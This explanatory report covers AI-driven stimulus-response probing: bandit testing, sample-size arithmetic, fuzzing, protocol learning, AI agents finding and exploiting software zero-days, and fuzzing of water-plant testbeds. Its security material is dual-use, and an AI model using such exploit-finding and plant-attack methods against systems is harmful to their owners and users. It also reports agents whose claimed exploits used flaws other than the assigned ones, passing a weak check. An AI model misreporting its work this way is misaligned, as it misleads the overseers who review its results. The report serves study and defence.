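# Using AI to probe people and IT systems for weaknesses through stimulus-response testing

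## What is stimulus-response testing, and why can it be used on both people and machines?

Stimulus-response testing is a way of studying a system from the outside. A tester sends an input, records the response, and uses it to choose the next input, without needing to know how the system works. Software engineers have long looked for faults this way, and online shops do something similar when they show two versions of a page to different visitors and keep the one that sells more. AI systems can now run such tests on software, industrial equipment and people, and they can run far more of them than a human tester could.

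Testers often use the method to look for vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone make a target act against its owner's interests, or against its own. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2021), in *The Coming AI Hackers*, uses two cases from tax law to distinguish vulnerabilities from other faults. The drafters of a 2017 US tax act made a typing error that classed military death benefits as earned income, and bereaved families received surprise bills of $10,000 or more. This was a bug but not a vulnerability, because nobody could use it to pay less tax. The companies that shifted profits through Irish and Dutch subsidiaries had found a vulnerability. An exploit is an input or procedure that uses a vulnerability, and a zero-day is a software vulnerability still unknown to the people who could fix it.

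### The probing loop

Probing, the short name for stimulus-response testing, runs in a loop:

1. Choose a stimulus, which can be anything that might make the target react: a data packet, a message, a reward, a picture.
2. Send it.
3. Record the response, meaning what the target observably does next. It may crash, pause, click or choose.
4. Update a model of the target. This can be a bare tally of what worked, or a neural network that predicts responses.
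5. Use the updated model to choose the next stimulus, and go round again.

In closed-loop probing, each stimulus depends on what the target did earlier. Open-loop probing follows a plan fixed in advance, as in a mass mailing that sends everyone the same text. Fuzzing, which means feeding a program many generated inputs and watching for faults, can be either.

Reinforcement learning automates the loop almost exactly. A system tries actions, and training makes it more likely to repeat the ones that earn more reward. If a particular response from the target earns the reward, the system learns to elicit that response. An AI agent, which plans and takes a series of actions with tools such as a browser or a command line, can also run the loop without further training by reading each result and deciding what to try next.

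Step 5 is difficult because the tester has to use what earlier trials taught by repeating the stimulus that has worked best so far, but also has to try new ones that might work better. Statisticians call this the trade-off between exploring and exploiting ("exploiting" here only means repeating what works). They study it as the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses among several slot machines with unknown payouts.

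Google (2013) described its solution, a bandit method built into its website-measurement service. Suppose that an old page turns 4% of visitors into buyers, a new page turns 5%, and the site gets 100 visits a day. A conventional test splits the visitors evenly and needs 22,330 of them, or 223 days, for a 95% chance of detecting the difference. The bandit method also starts with an even split, but after each day it computes the probability that each page is the better one and divides the next day's visitors in that proportion. If the old page has a lucky first day and now looks 70% likely to be better, it gets 70% of the second day's traffic. The effect of early luck shrinks as results accumulate. In 500 simulated runs, the bandit test ended 175 days sooner on average than the conventional one, and it picked the better page 482 times. Every run had a real difference to find, so the simulations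 didn't measure how often the method would declare a winner between two equal pages.

### People and machines as targets

Stimulus-response testing works on any black box, whatever it is made of. A black box is a target whose inputs and outputs a tester can see but whose inner workings the tester cannot. A program is a black box to a tester who doesn't have its source code, and a person is one for most practical purposes.

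Some writers claim a closer likeness between people and machines. In *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Security*, Schneier (2026) praised an essay by K. Melton that sorts human cognition into five layers with parallels to IT systems. One layer, the "NeuroCompiler", interprets sensory input before a person becomes aware of it, and Melton places most cognitive exploits there. She says the NeuroCompiler is her term for what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1. One of Schneier's readers objected that comparing brains with computers tends to confuse more than it clarifies. Probing can work even if the comparison is wrong, but the target must stay the same long enough for someone to learn from it, and people and machines differ a good deal in this respect.

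A tester can reset a program to the state it was in before the last input, or run a thousand identical copies side by side. Neither is possible with a person, because reading one message changes how they read the next, and they can't be copied. Some machines are also hard to reset. Engineers can restart operational technology (the computers and networks that control physical processes such as power supply and water treatment), but restarting it may interrupt the supply and won't undo any damage to the equipment.

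The second difference is noise. Most programs respond to the same input in the same way every time, except for faults such as those that depend on split-second timing, which are notoriously annoying to track down. People's responses usually vary. The same person may click on a message in the evening that she ignored at breakfast, so a tester can only estimate the probability of a response.

Trials can be inexpensive on people as well as machines. Trying one more input on a copy of a program takes very little computing time. A laboratory has to recruit and pay its volunteers, but an online service can experiment on the people who already use it. Scott (2014), in *Multi-armed bandit experiments in the online service economy*, points out that the main cost of experimenting there is opportunity cost, the business lost by showing some people the worse option. In Google's example, each visitor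 sent to the weaker page loses the business an average of a hundredth of a sale. Writing the stimuli used to cost money too. Carlini, in *machines of ruthless efficiency*, worries that language models will make phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money) cheap enough to run at scale, since nobody has to pay a human attacker, and that they will generate addictive content or propaganda tailored to each individual.

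Last, people sometimes realise that they are being tested, and then they may refuse, play along or give the answer they think the tester wants. An ordinary program can't become suspicious, but its makers can program it to detect a test. Schneier's example is Volkswagen, whose engineers programmed cars to recognise an emissions test and to switch on the full emissions controls only while it lasted. On the road the cars emitted up to forty times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Scientists at West Virginia University uncovered this by measuring the cars on the road, where the software did not recognise a test. People can also be unaware of a test, as a visitor who sees one of two versions of a web page usually is. The target's ability to tell a test from ordinary use therefore matters more here than whether it is a person or a machine.

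### How many trials it takes

The difference in noise has the largest practical consequences. If a program crashes when a tester feeds it a malformed file, the tester can reset it and send the same file again. A second crash is enough to confirm the fault.

Now suppose that a charity has two appeals, and that 7% of people would respond to one and 5% to the other. How many people must receive each before the charity can tell which is better? The standard approximation is:

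n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of people per message, and p₁ and p₂ are the two response rates. The z values set the standard of proof. A 5% significance level, meaning a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists, gives z₁ = 1.96. A power of 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size if it does exist, gives z₂ = 0.84. With these numbers:

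n = 7.84 × (0.0651 + 0.0475) / 0.0004 ≈ 2,207

So the charity needs about 2,200 people per message, or 4,400 in all. A slightly different version of the formula, in *Statistical primer*, gives nearly the same answer.

The formula divides by the squared difference between the two rates, which is the main reason small differences need large samples. *Quality of Essential Medicines from Different Sources in Enugu and Anambra, Nigeria* used the formula to plan a comparison of substandard drugs from two kinds of seller. The expected rates were 12.3% and 28.2%, so 97 samples per group were enough. A worked example in *Outcome measurements in orthopedic* compares 5% with 10% and needs 433 patients per group. If the charity's second appeal drew 6% instead of 5%, halving the gap, the charity would need about 9,500 people per message.

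Sending 4,400 messages to a single person at one a day would take twelve years, and the person would tire of both appeals long before then. No learner can find an effect of this size in one individual's yes-or-no responses. It has to pool the responses of many people, on the assumption that the next person resembles them.

Pooling people's responses shows which message works better on average, but that may not be the one that works on you. A learner can group people by age, habits or past behaviour and compare the messages within each group, but ten groups need ten times as many people, about 44,000 for two messages. Testing a thousand messages without grouping people takes about 2.2 million. Bandit methods need fewer people because they stop testing options that have little chance of winning. In Google's simulation with six versions of a page, the conventional test would have run for 919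 days, while the bandit took 88 on average.

Finer measurements also help. A click either happens or doesn't, while the time someone spends on a post varies by degrees. By the formula for averages in *Statistical primer*, detecting a shift in reading time of half a standard deviation (a measure of how much people ordinarily vary) takes about 63 people per message. Detecting a shift of a fifth of a standard deviation takes about 390.

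Another way around the problem is to train a surrogate model to imitate the target. The learner collects a large set of past responses, trains the surrogate to predict them, tries thousands of stimuli on it, and sends only the most promising to real people. Trials on the surrogate cost almost nothing and don't alert anyone, which also makes it useful for testing machines that must not break. But some of the surrogate's predictions are wrong, and a hard search for the best stimulus tends to find those whose effect it overestimates, so the results still have to be checked on the real target. Experiments have to establish how well such models predict human choices.

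### Two early warnings

Schneier's 2021 report treats computers, tax codes and minds as targets of the same kind. He defines a hack as something that follows a system's rules but subverts their intent, at the expense of some other part of the system. Any system of rules can be hacked, and he includes the brain, which evolved for life in small family groups and relies on shortcuts that others can abuse. Persuasion is any communication that changes what people think or do, and manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people, exploiting their weaknesses or bypassing their judgement. Much of what Schneier calls cognitive hacking is manipulation. He claims that a machine can persuade faster than a person can, reach more people at once and tailor its message to each of them, but not that its persuasion is inherently worse.

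Schneier also says that, to find new hacks by itself, an AI would need rules in a form that a computer can process, a goal, and feedback on how well it is doing. He therefore expected financial systems to come first, and thought that the ambiguity of most human institutions would protect them for a while. The requirement for computer-readable rules seems too strong. Schneier himself describes recommendation engines that "continuously tried things, saw the results" and moved towards whatever kept users engaged. Those systems had no formal rules of human psychology, only posts to show and reactions to count, which is all the probing loop requires. The reactions were also gameable feedback, meaning approval that a system can win by means that harm or mislead the person who gives it.

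In *When AIs Start Hacking*, a shorter essay from the same month, Schneier admits to some hyperbole and is moderately hopeful. He expects defenders to benefit in the long run because software companies and legislators can use the same tools to find weaknesses in their own code and draft laws before release. Before that, he expects a dangerous period in which old code and old laws remain vulnerable.

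Several of his claims are empirical. He guessed that AI systems would routinely beat human teams at hacking contests in less than a decade, which contest results can confirm or refute. In 2016, the one machine that entered such a contest against human teams came last. Someone can test whether an AI finds new tax loopholes by giving it a tax code and having lawyers count them. He also believed it would be a long time before AI could simulate how people behave, which can be tested by comparing surrogates with real people. But he also suggests that some financial hacks will be beyond human comprehension, so nobody will ever notice them, and it's hard to see what observation could count against that.

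The second warning, *AI Safety is Dropping the Ball on Clown Attacks*, is much more alarmed in tone. It appeared in 2023 on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI risk. The author uses "clown attack" to mean making sure that an idea's most visible advocates are low-status people, so that everyone else avoids the idea for fear of looking like them. The author calls this sensitivity to status a zero-day in the human brain and thinks it more than 90% likely that the brain is highly vulnerable to such attacks.

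The clown attack mainly illustrates a larger argument, though, which is that whoever controls a social media feed can have a bandit algorithm try combinations of posts until one measurably shifts people's thinking. The operator doesn't need to know why it works. Data on millions of users then help predict which approach will work on similar people. The author thinks this has been feasible for about a decade, so the burden of proof should fall on anyone who claims that our minds are safe.

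The sample-size arithmetic partly supports this, because searching through thousands of stimuli takes millions of people, and few organisations besides the large platforms have that many. It doesn't support the post's claim that mathematics requires such experiments to be covert and enormous, since a few thousand willing volunteers are enough to compare two messages. The term "zero-day" also fits poorly, because people have long known that a disreputable advocate can turn others against a good idea. And while a software exploit may give an attacker complete control of a machine, a 2-point change in a response rate leaves nearly everyone doing what they would have done anyway. Small effects might add up over years of daily exposure, but that needs to be measured.

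Most of the mechanism can be tested by experiment. Researchers can randomly assign people to hear the same argument from a high-status or a low-status speaker and see who is still willing to consider it. They can compare a feed ordered by a bandit algorithm with one in random order, measuring attitudes before and after. They can also check whether a stimulus that worked on one group works on new people with similar traits. The claim that governments or intelligence agencies already use clown attacks deliberately, which the author considers more than 70% likely, is harder to test. Leaked documents or a whistleblower could confirm it, but the post offers only suggestive examples, such as the disreputable people who came to be associated with the Covid lab-leak hypothesis. The author concedes that such an attack is very hard to tell from noise, because plenty of disreputable people take up ideas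 without anyone arranging it.

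## How does AI find faults in software by sending inputs and watching the results?

Fuzzing is the simplest way to probe software. The most basic fuzzers pass random bytes to the target as if they were a file or a network message. Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, came up with the idea in the late 1980s, when a thunderstorm put noise on his dial-up line and the garbled commands kept crashing ordinary Unix programs. He and his students then deliberately fed random input to programs and crashed between a quarter and a third of those they tested on each version of Unix.

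A crash can be the first sign of a vulnerability. Programs written in C or C++ store data in blocks of memory, and neither language prevents a program from writing past the end of one block and overwriting whatever comes next. This often crashes the program, but an attacker who can control what it writes may be able to take it over. Testers catch these memory errors with tools such as AddressSanitizer, which halts a program as soon as it accesses memory it shouldn't, even if the program would otherwise have kept running with no visible problem.

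### Fuzzing with feedback

Random bytes seldom get far into a program. An image viewer reads the start of a file, finds that it doesn't match any image format, and stops, so the fuzzer never reaches the code that decodes images. It helps to start from valid files, known as seeds, and make small changes to them. It helps much more to record which parts of the code each input reaches. AFL, a widely used fuzzer, works roughly like this:

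1. Fill a pool with a few seeds.
2. Take an input from the pool and mutate it, for instance by flipping a bit, deleting some bytes or joining two files together.
3. Run the target on the mutated input and record which branches of the code it reaches.
4. If the target crashes, save the input for an engineer to look at.
5. If the input reached a branch that no earlier input had reached, add it to the pool. Otherwise throw it away.
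6. Go back to step 2.

Engineers call this coverage-guided fuzzing. It is closed-loop probing in which the model of the target is very crude, just the pool and a list of the branches reached so far. Nobody has to understand the code, but the target isn't quite a black box, because the fuzzer has to track which branches run, usually using extra instructions that the compiler adds to the program.

Suppose a program crashes only when the first four bytes of a file have one particular value. Each byte can take 256 values, so there are 256⁴, or about 4.3 billion, possibilities. Without feedback, a fuzzer that guesses all four bytes at random needs about 4.3 billion tries on average, which takes about 50 days at a thousand tries a second.

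Now suppose the program checks the bytes one at a time and stops at the first wrong one. When a guess gets the first byte right, the program moves on to the second, and the fuzzer detects that it has reached a new branch. The fuzzer keeps that input and only has to find the remaining bytes. Each byte takes 256 tries on average, so all four take about 4 × 256 = 1,024 tries, or roughly a second. For n bytes, blind guessing takes 256ⁿ tries and guided guessing takes 256 × n. With eight bytes, blind guessing would take 585 million years and guided guessing would take two seconds.

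The figure of 1,024 holds only if the fuzzer changes one byte per try and always picks the right one. A real fuzzer has no information about which bytes matter. If it changes one random byte in a file of 1,000, it makes the right change once in 256,000 tries on average, so the four bytes take about a million tries, or 17 minutes, which is still practical.

The assumption that the program checks each byte separately matters more, because many programs compare all four bytes at once. An input with three correct bytes then reaches the same code as an input with none, so the fuzzer again needs 4.3 billion tries. Engineers can get round this by having the compiler split the comparison into four, or by reading the expected value while the program runs and copying it into the input. Neither method gets a fuzzer past a well-designed cryptographic signature check, which rejects a nearly correct forgery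 in the same way as a completely wrong one.

### What machine learning added before language models

A fuzzer has to decide which input to mutate next, which is the multi-armed bandit problem again. Each input in the pool is like a slot machine, and a win is a mutation that reaches new code. Unlike a web page that sells well, a good input becomes less useful over time, because the fuzzer soon exhausts the new code it can easily reach from that input. Researchers have therefore built fuzzers that keep estimating how likely each input is to lead to new code and divide their time accordingly.

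Machine learning can also supply the inputs. In 2017 Patrice Godefroid and colleagues at Microsoft trained a neural network on the contents of PDF files and used it to write new ones to test a PDF reader. The better the network learned the format, the more correct its files were, but correct files are the least likely to make a program fail. As a compromise, they let the network write most of each file but sometimes, where it was very confident of the next character, substituted a very unlikely one.

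Other researchers tried surrogate models. Dongdong She and colleagues trained a network to predict which branches an input would reach, then used it to choose which bytes to change. They reported in 2019 that this method beat the best existing fuzzers. When Maria-Irina Nicolae and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2023, ordinary coverage-guided fuzzers nearly always did better. A surrogate adds little when inputs can already be tested so quickly on the real program.

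### Learning a protocol from its replies

Some faults don't cause a crash, so a fuzzer that watches only for crashes will miss them. For example, a server might send private files to someone who hasn't logged in. Model learning can find some of these faults by working out, from the program's replies alone, what states it can be in and which messages move it between them.

For example, a server might accept three messages, LOGIN, READ and RESET, where LOGIN includes a valid password. The learner opens a new connection for each test so that the server always starts in the same state. When the learner sends READ, the server refuses. When the learner sends LOGIN and then READ, the server returns data. READ got different replies, so LOGIN must have moved the server into a different state. The learner then sends LOGIN twice, followed by READ, and gets data again. The second LOGIN made no visible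 difference, so for now the learner treats one login and two logins as the same state.

Dana Angluin turned this reasoning into an algorithm in 1987. Two sequences of messages lead to the same state if the replies after both are the same whatever the learner sends next. The learner keeps a table with a row for each sequence it has tried and a column for each continuation, and merges the rows that match. It draws a map of the states from the table, then checks the map by sending more sequences and comparing the server's replies with the map's predictions. If a prediction is wrong, the map lacks a state, so the learner extends the table and redraws the map.

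Suppose one of these checks shows that RESET followed by READ returns data. The map now has a route to the private files that bypasses LOGIN. An engineer can see at a glance that something is wrong, even though nothing has crashed.

Angluin's algorithm needs far fewer tests than trying every sequence of messages. Ten kinds of message can form 100 million sequences of length eight. An improved version of the algorithm needs on the order of k × n² tests to learn a system with k kinds of message and n states, so ten kinds of message and eight states take several hundred tests, plus those used to check the learned map of the system. No number of checks can guarantee that the map is complete unless the tester knows in advance how many states there could be, because a state may appear only after one long and precise sequence.

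In 2015, Joeri de Ruiter and Erik Poll used model learning to test implementations of TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. They found new security flaws in three implementations without needing the source code. The learning was automatic, but a person still had to examine each unusual path through the learned models and decide whether it was dangerous.

### Agents that read, guess and test

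None of these methods involves any idea of what the code is for. Language models have learned from a great deal of code and writing about code, so they can read a function and notice, say, that nothing checks the length of a message before copying it. The security researcher Sean Heelan, in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, showed in 2025 that reading alone could be enough. He gave source code from the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network to OpenAI's o3 model, without any tools for running it, and o3 found a zero-day. (The kernel is the core of an operating system, and it controls everything else on the machine.)

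The method was unreliable, though. According to Beebom's *OpenAI’s o3 AI Found a Zero-Day Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel*, o3 found another flaw, which Heelan already knew about, in only 8 of 100 runs. If each run independently has an 8% chance of finding the flaw, it takes 28 runs to have a 90% chance of finding it at least once. Someone then has to pick out the true report, and models that only read code also write convincing reports of bugs that don't exist.

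An AI agent can test its own guesses about where software might fail. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic set up agents to look for zero-days. Engineers put a program and its source code in a container, an isolated environment with no internet connection, and gave the agent a short instruction that amounted to "find a security vulnerability". The agent read the code and formed a hypothesis about where it might fail. It then ran the program to test this hypothesis, adding debugging code where necessary, and revised the hypothesis or tried another. Finally, it reported either no bug or a bug with steps to reproduce it.

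Many copies of the same agent tend to find the same bug, so the engineers assigned each copy a different file. To decide which files to check first, they had the model rate each one from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting bug. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, and one that processes raw data from the internet would get a 5. A final agent then judged whether each reported bug was real and important, which filtered out bugs that would affect almost nobody.

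Reading the code suggests where to probe, and it can lead to faults that a fuzzer would hardly ever hit. Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model in these tests, found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video-processing library that researchers have fuzzed heavily and written whole papers about fuzzing. The flaw appears only when a single video frame has far more parts than any real video would have. A fuzzer that makes small mutations to real videos is very unlikely to produce such a frame, and it probably gets little feedback as it gets closer, much like the fuzzer that faces all four bytes at once. Someone reading the code can see that the number of parts has no limit and ask what happens when it gets too big.

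Probing then shows whether a reading of the code was right, since reading can suggest a danger that doesn't exist or underestimate a real one. In FreeBSD, a free operating system used mostly on servers, Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old memory error. Carlini and colleagues admit that, from the source code alone, they might have thought a standard protection made it harmless. The agent's attempt to exploit the error showed that the protection didn't apply there, and that anyone on the internet could use the flaw to take complete control of an affected server.

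Agents can also run fuzzers. OpenAI says that engineers at the security firm Trail of Bits set goals for OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber model, which then built a fuzzing laboratory, used coverage feedback to decide which parts of the code to test next, and dropped weak leads. The setup took less than a day. Trail of Bits, an OpenAI partner, estimates that it would have taken at least several weeks by hand, but this is not based on a timed comparison. The firm also built a system that works mostly by reading. It extracts patterns from old vulnerabilities and looks for similar mistakes in other code.

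### When the source code is closed

Companies that keep their source code secret still have to give customers the compiled program, which consists of instructions for the processor. Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview reconstruct plausible source code from compiled programs, then gave the agent both the reconstruction and the compiled program and told it to check its findings against the compiled program. They say it found flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems, including some that would let an attacker take down servers remotely and others that gave full control of smartphones. None of these flaws had a public fix at the time, so outsiders couldn't check the claim.

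A tester who has only the compiled program can still do nearly everything described so far and can watch which branches run, though monitoring slows each trial. Keeping the source code secret therefore makes testing harder but doesn't prevent it.

A program that runs only on somebody else's computer is much closer to a true black box, because the tester sees only replies, error messages and delays. Random fuzzing still works, and so does model learning if the server allows enough fresh connections, but coverage guidance doesn't. In the four-byte example, the tester needs billions of guesses unless the server reacts differently to a partly correct value. Each guess has to cross a network, and the server may block the sender after a few dozen. Crashing the server may end the test until someone restarts it, and crashing an industrial controller can do far more harm.

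An agent can narrow the gap by recognising from the replies which software the server runs. If that software is freely available, a tester can study a copy in private. The copy will be a much better stand-in than any surrogate model, although the real server may have different settings. Anthropic did all its closed-source work offline, and OpenAI tested Linux on its own virtual machines, so their results are little evidence of what AI can do without a copy of the target.

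### The Mythos Preview tests

In one test, published on 7 April 2026, Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with two earlier models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, on about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes them. Each model got one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, where outside data enters a program. The testers graded the worst crash from 1, a basic crash, to 5, complete control over what the program does next.

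The earlier models each produced between 150 and 175 crashes at level 1, about 100 at level 2, and one at level 3. Mythos Preview produced 595 at levels 1 and 2, a few at levels 3 and 4, and ten at level 5, all in fully patched programs. Its crashes came to about one for every twelve entry points, in software that fuzzers had already tested for years.

The difference was larger in a test of exploit writing. The test used flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the part of the Firefox browser that runs web pages' code, and that Mozilla, Firefox's maker, had since fixed. In several hundred attempts to turn those flaws into working exploits, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Anthropic says that it didn't train Mythos Preview specifically to write exploits and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently.

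The searches for zero-days used the read-and-test method. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that let anyone crash an OpenBSD machine over the network. The run that found it cost less than $50. Carlini and colleagues rightly say this figure means little, since nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000. The agent worked on the FreeBSD flaw for several hours, across hundreds of files, with no human help after the first request. An independent firm had got Opus 4.6 to exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance.

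Mythos Preview found Linux kernel flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it hadn't managed to exploit any of them, because of the kernel's several layers of defence. It did better at attacks that start from an ordinary user's account, and in nearly a dozen cases it combined two, three or four flaws to gain full control of the machine. It also found a memory error in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps cloud customers' systems apart, but couldn't build a working exploit.

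Anthropic claims that the model found thousands more vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Outsiders could check very few of them in April, because developers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities it had found. The flaws in OpenBSD and FreeBSD are public, and version 8.1 of FFmpeg fixed three others. Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints of its reports on some of the rest. A fingerprint doesn't reveal what a report says, but once Anthropic releases the text, anyone can confirm that the company had it in April. Anthropic promised to release each report within 135 days of notifying the developer.

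Anthropic also paid security contractors to check the reports before it sent them out. In 198 cases, the contractors gave the same severity rating as the model 89% of the time and were within one level 98% of the time. These rates may not hold for the thousands of other findings, because Anthropic sent the contractors the bugs that looked most severe rather than a random sample.

Most of these tests concern memory errors, which Anthropic chose partly because they are easy to verify. Anthropic had earlier sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs found by Opus 4.6, and all of them were real. No tool like AddressSanitizer exists for logic bugs, where the program does something its designers never meant to allow but breaks no rule that a machine can check. Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview reliably finds these too, including ways to log in without a password, but they acknowledge that they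 can't validate such findings nearly as well, so this claim deserves less confidence than the crash counts.

### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

In mid-October 2026 OpenAI ran a larger search on a single target, the latest Linux kernel, using the model it released to selected customers on 5 November as GPT-6 Cyber. It looked mainly for privilege-escalation flaws, which let someone with an ordinary account on a machine gain root access, or complete control. To use one, an attacker must first get onto the machine some other way. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* gives the results of each stage, and ENTER.CO's *OpenAI* reports how much code the agents examined.

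| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Choose code that ordinary users can reach | 5,034 targets, about 2.8 million of more than 40 million lines |
| Search that code for possible bugs | 2,308 candidates within 12 hours |
| Try to trigger each one in a virtual machine | 1,724 reproduced in 30 hours |
| Build exploits for the most promising | 1,169 that gave root access, 291 that leaked information |
| Merge exploits that used the same flaw | 948 distinct privilege-escalation flaws |

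The run cost $1,213,430 in API credits (fees for using the model), or about $1,280 per distinct flaw. These figures exclude the salaries of the people who built the system and reviewed its output.

The agents reproduced about three quarters of the candidates. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, faulty analysis by the model apparently accounted for only 3% of the rest. A real bug can be hard to reproduce because it depends on particular hardware or precise timing.

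The figure of 948 depends on what counts as one flaw. Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6 Cyber* reports that OpenAI grouped exploits by the patch that would fix them. This rule is sensible, but the agents also wrote the patches, and a patch that fixes only part of a flaw would cause that flaw to be counted twice. Human reviewers who check the patches should catch some of these cases.

In an early run, the agents claimed 200 successful root exploits, each supposedly using a flaw that OpenAI had assigned, but human reviewers found that 20 of them had reached root through some other zero-day. A check for root access alone would have passed all 200. Engineers who relied on those 20 could have misjudged the danger of the assigned flaws and overlooked the ones the agents had used. OpenAI tightened the instructions and added an independent check that each exploit used the assigned flaw. Its researchers also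 review every exploit, patch and severity rating before sending anything to the Linux maintainers.

Earlier OpenAI models found far fewer flaws. TechRadar credits GPT-5.5-Cyber with 24 privilege-escalation exploits, and ENTER.CO reports that a July run with GPT-5.6 Sol found 166 for $513,690, or about $3,100 each. The October run cost 2.4 times as much and found 5.7 times as many. OpenAI may also have improved the system around the model between the two runs, so the model may not account for all of the gain.

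OpenAI also tried a harder target, an adapted version of the hardened kernel from kernelCTF, a Google programme that pays researchers for working exploits. The agents produced 21 privilege-escalation exploits in 112 hours, at a cost of $32,936. The programme had accepted 26 confirmed zero-day exploits of this kind from everyone else in 2026. OpenAI estimates that its 21 would earn about $1.5 million if Google accepted them, but Google's judges would have to confirm each one first.

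A higher estimate values the 948 exploits at between $18.9 million and $66.3 million, based on the $20,000 and $70,000 that two hacking contests have paid for a single Linux exploit. Contests pay that much because such exploits are rare, and nobody would pay those prices for all 948. TechRadar said OpenAI's report reads like guerrilla marketing, which seems a fair criticism of this estimate.

Outsiders had confirmed only some of the 948 flaws by the end of the scan and manual analysis, which took ten days. Linux maintainers had patched 61 of them in the main version of the kernel and had patches for another 43 waiting. A further 299 had been reported and were under public discussion. If these groups don't overlap, the other 545 flaws, more than half, had not reached any of these stages. TechRadar notes that some of the flaws weren't new, so other people may have found and reported some of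 the 61 independently, but a maintainer had still agreed that each of the 61 needed fixing. OpenAI had sent out hundreds of reports and patches by then, starting with the most serious flaws.

Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote on 8 November that fixes were arriving faster than new reports, "and that sounds lovely if true", according to ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel*. He was talking about AI-related fixes to the kernel in general, so his remark doesn't show how many of OpenAI's 948 flaws remain open.

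OpenAI's researchers noticed ten exploitation techniques that were new to them and to the outside kernel experts they consulted. The same model also found 81 serious vulnerabilities in Firefox. Hardwareluxx reports that Mozilla itself rated them as serious and had fixed more than 60, a higher confirmed share than for Linux.

### The Java flaw

Calif, a small security start-up, announced on 17 November 2026 that it had found a critical flaw in OpenJDK, the open-source version of Java on which most others depend. It used the same kind of model, but without a million-dollar budget. Volz and Freedman, in *AI helps find major security bug in Java*, report that the model was GPT-6 Cyber and that about 90% of Fortune 500 companies use Java.

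Calif's researcher Quang Luong told OpenAI's Codex agent to look at the compiler, the cryptography and other complicated parts of the code. According to Mediasat's *Security startup Calif finds critical Java flaw, Oracle patches it* (2026), most of the early findings were useless, but after about 20 minutes of persistent prompting the agent flagged a memory error in the code that turns text back into binary data. Calif says the discovery took about an hour, a first working exploit took two more, and the AI bill was under $200. These figures come from a successful search directed by an expert who knew where to point the agent and when to keep pushing. Like the $50 figure for the OpenBSD run, they don't show what a typical search costs.

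The faulty code is a shortcut that runs only on certain Intel and AMD processors. A fuzzer on any other machine would never execute it, but an agent can read it anywhere. ITPro's *Java4Shell* says the flaw had escaped notice for more than a decade, but the affected versions that Mediasat lists start with 17.0.6, which came out in January 2023.

Outsiders quickly confirmed the main finding. Oracle, which owns the Java trademark, released a fix on the day of the announcement and rated the flaw 8.1 out of 10. Calif rated it 9.2 using a newer version of the scoring system, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. ITPro reports that researchers at another security firm, Blackpoint Cyber, used the flaw to crash a Java application and extract secrets from its memory. There was no evidence at the time that criminals had used it, according to Financial Express' *Why a new security flaw in Java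 has triggered urgent advisories worldwide*.

Calif's most serious claim is that the flaw let it run its own code on widely used business software, including the login system Keycloak, without an account. The only evidence so far is Calif's own demonstrations, because the company is keeping the exploits private until users have updated Java.

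## Can the same probing find weak points in power, water and other industrial systems?

Operational technology runs factories, transport, and power and water supplies, according to the UK government's *Cyber security vulnerabilities of operational technologies*. Sensors measure things like the level in a tank or the pressure in a pipe. Small industrial computers, called programmable logic controllers, read the measurements and send commands to actuators, which are the pumps, valves and motors that change something physical. The sensors then measure the result, and the process repeats.

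A plant may keep the same controllers for decades because even a software update can mean stopping production, whereas an office can usually patch or replace a computer within a day. Many older controllers carry out any correctly formed command without checking who sent it, since their designers assumed that only trusted staff would be on the network.

The tester also looks for a different response, because a plant can become dangerous while all its software works perfectly. If a tank has room for another 1,000 litres and gains a net 50 litres a minute, it overflows after 20 minutes. Opening an inlet valve and switching off an outlet pump are both everyday commands, but the combination becomes dangerous if it lasts long enough.

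Each trial on a slow physical process takes a long time, but it gives good feedback. Water in a tank rises steadily before it overflows, so every reading shows whether the last choice helped. The program that checks four bytes one at a time also gives feedback at each step, which makes it easy for a coverage-guided fuzzer.

### Smart fuzzing on two water testbeds

*Learning-Guided Network Fuzzing for Testing Cyber-Physical System Defences* (Chen, Poskitt and colleagues, 2019) describes "smart fuzzing", a method that uses this feedback to search automatically for dangerous settings. It is meant for engineers testing a plant's defences. The team tried it on two working testbeds: a treatment plant that makes five gallons of drinking water a minute and a small distribution network that supplies six consumer tanks.

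The study assumes that an intruder already controls the plant's network and can read every sensor, send commands to every actuator and block the genuine ones. It therefore measures how much harm someone could do from inside, and leaves open how hard it is to get there. The method has five steps:

1. Collect records of normal operation. The researchers used logs that covered seven days at the treatment plant and 14 at the distribution network, with one entry per second.
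2. Train a surrogate model on the logs. Given the current sensor readings and a proposed setting for every actuator, it predicts the next readings.
3. Choose a goal, such as an overflow in one tank, and a score that rises as the plant gets closer to it.
4. Search for up to ten seconds for the actuator settings with the best predicted score.
5. Apply those settings to the real plant. Hold them while the readings keep moving towards the goal, and search again if they stop.

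For a single sensor the score is very simple. It is the reading itself if the goal is to push the reading too high, and minus the reading if the goal is to push it too low. The researchers also considered a combined score for many sensors:

f = Σ r / d

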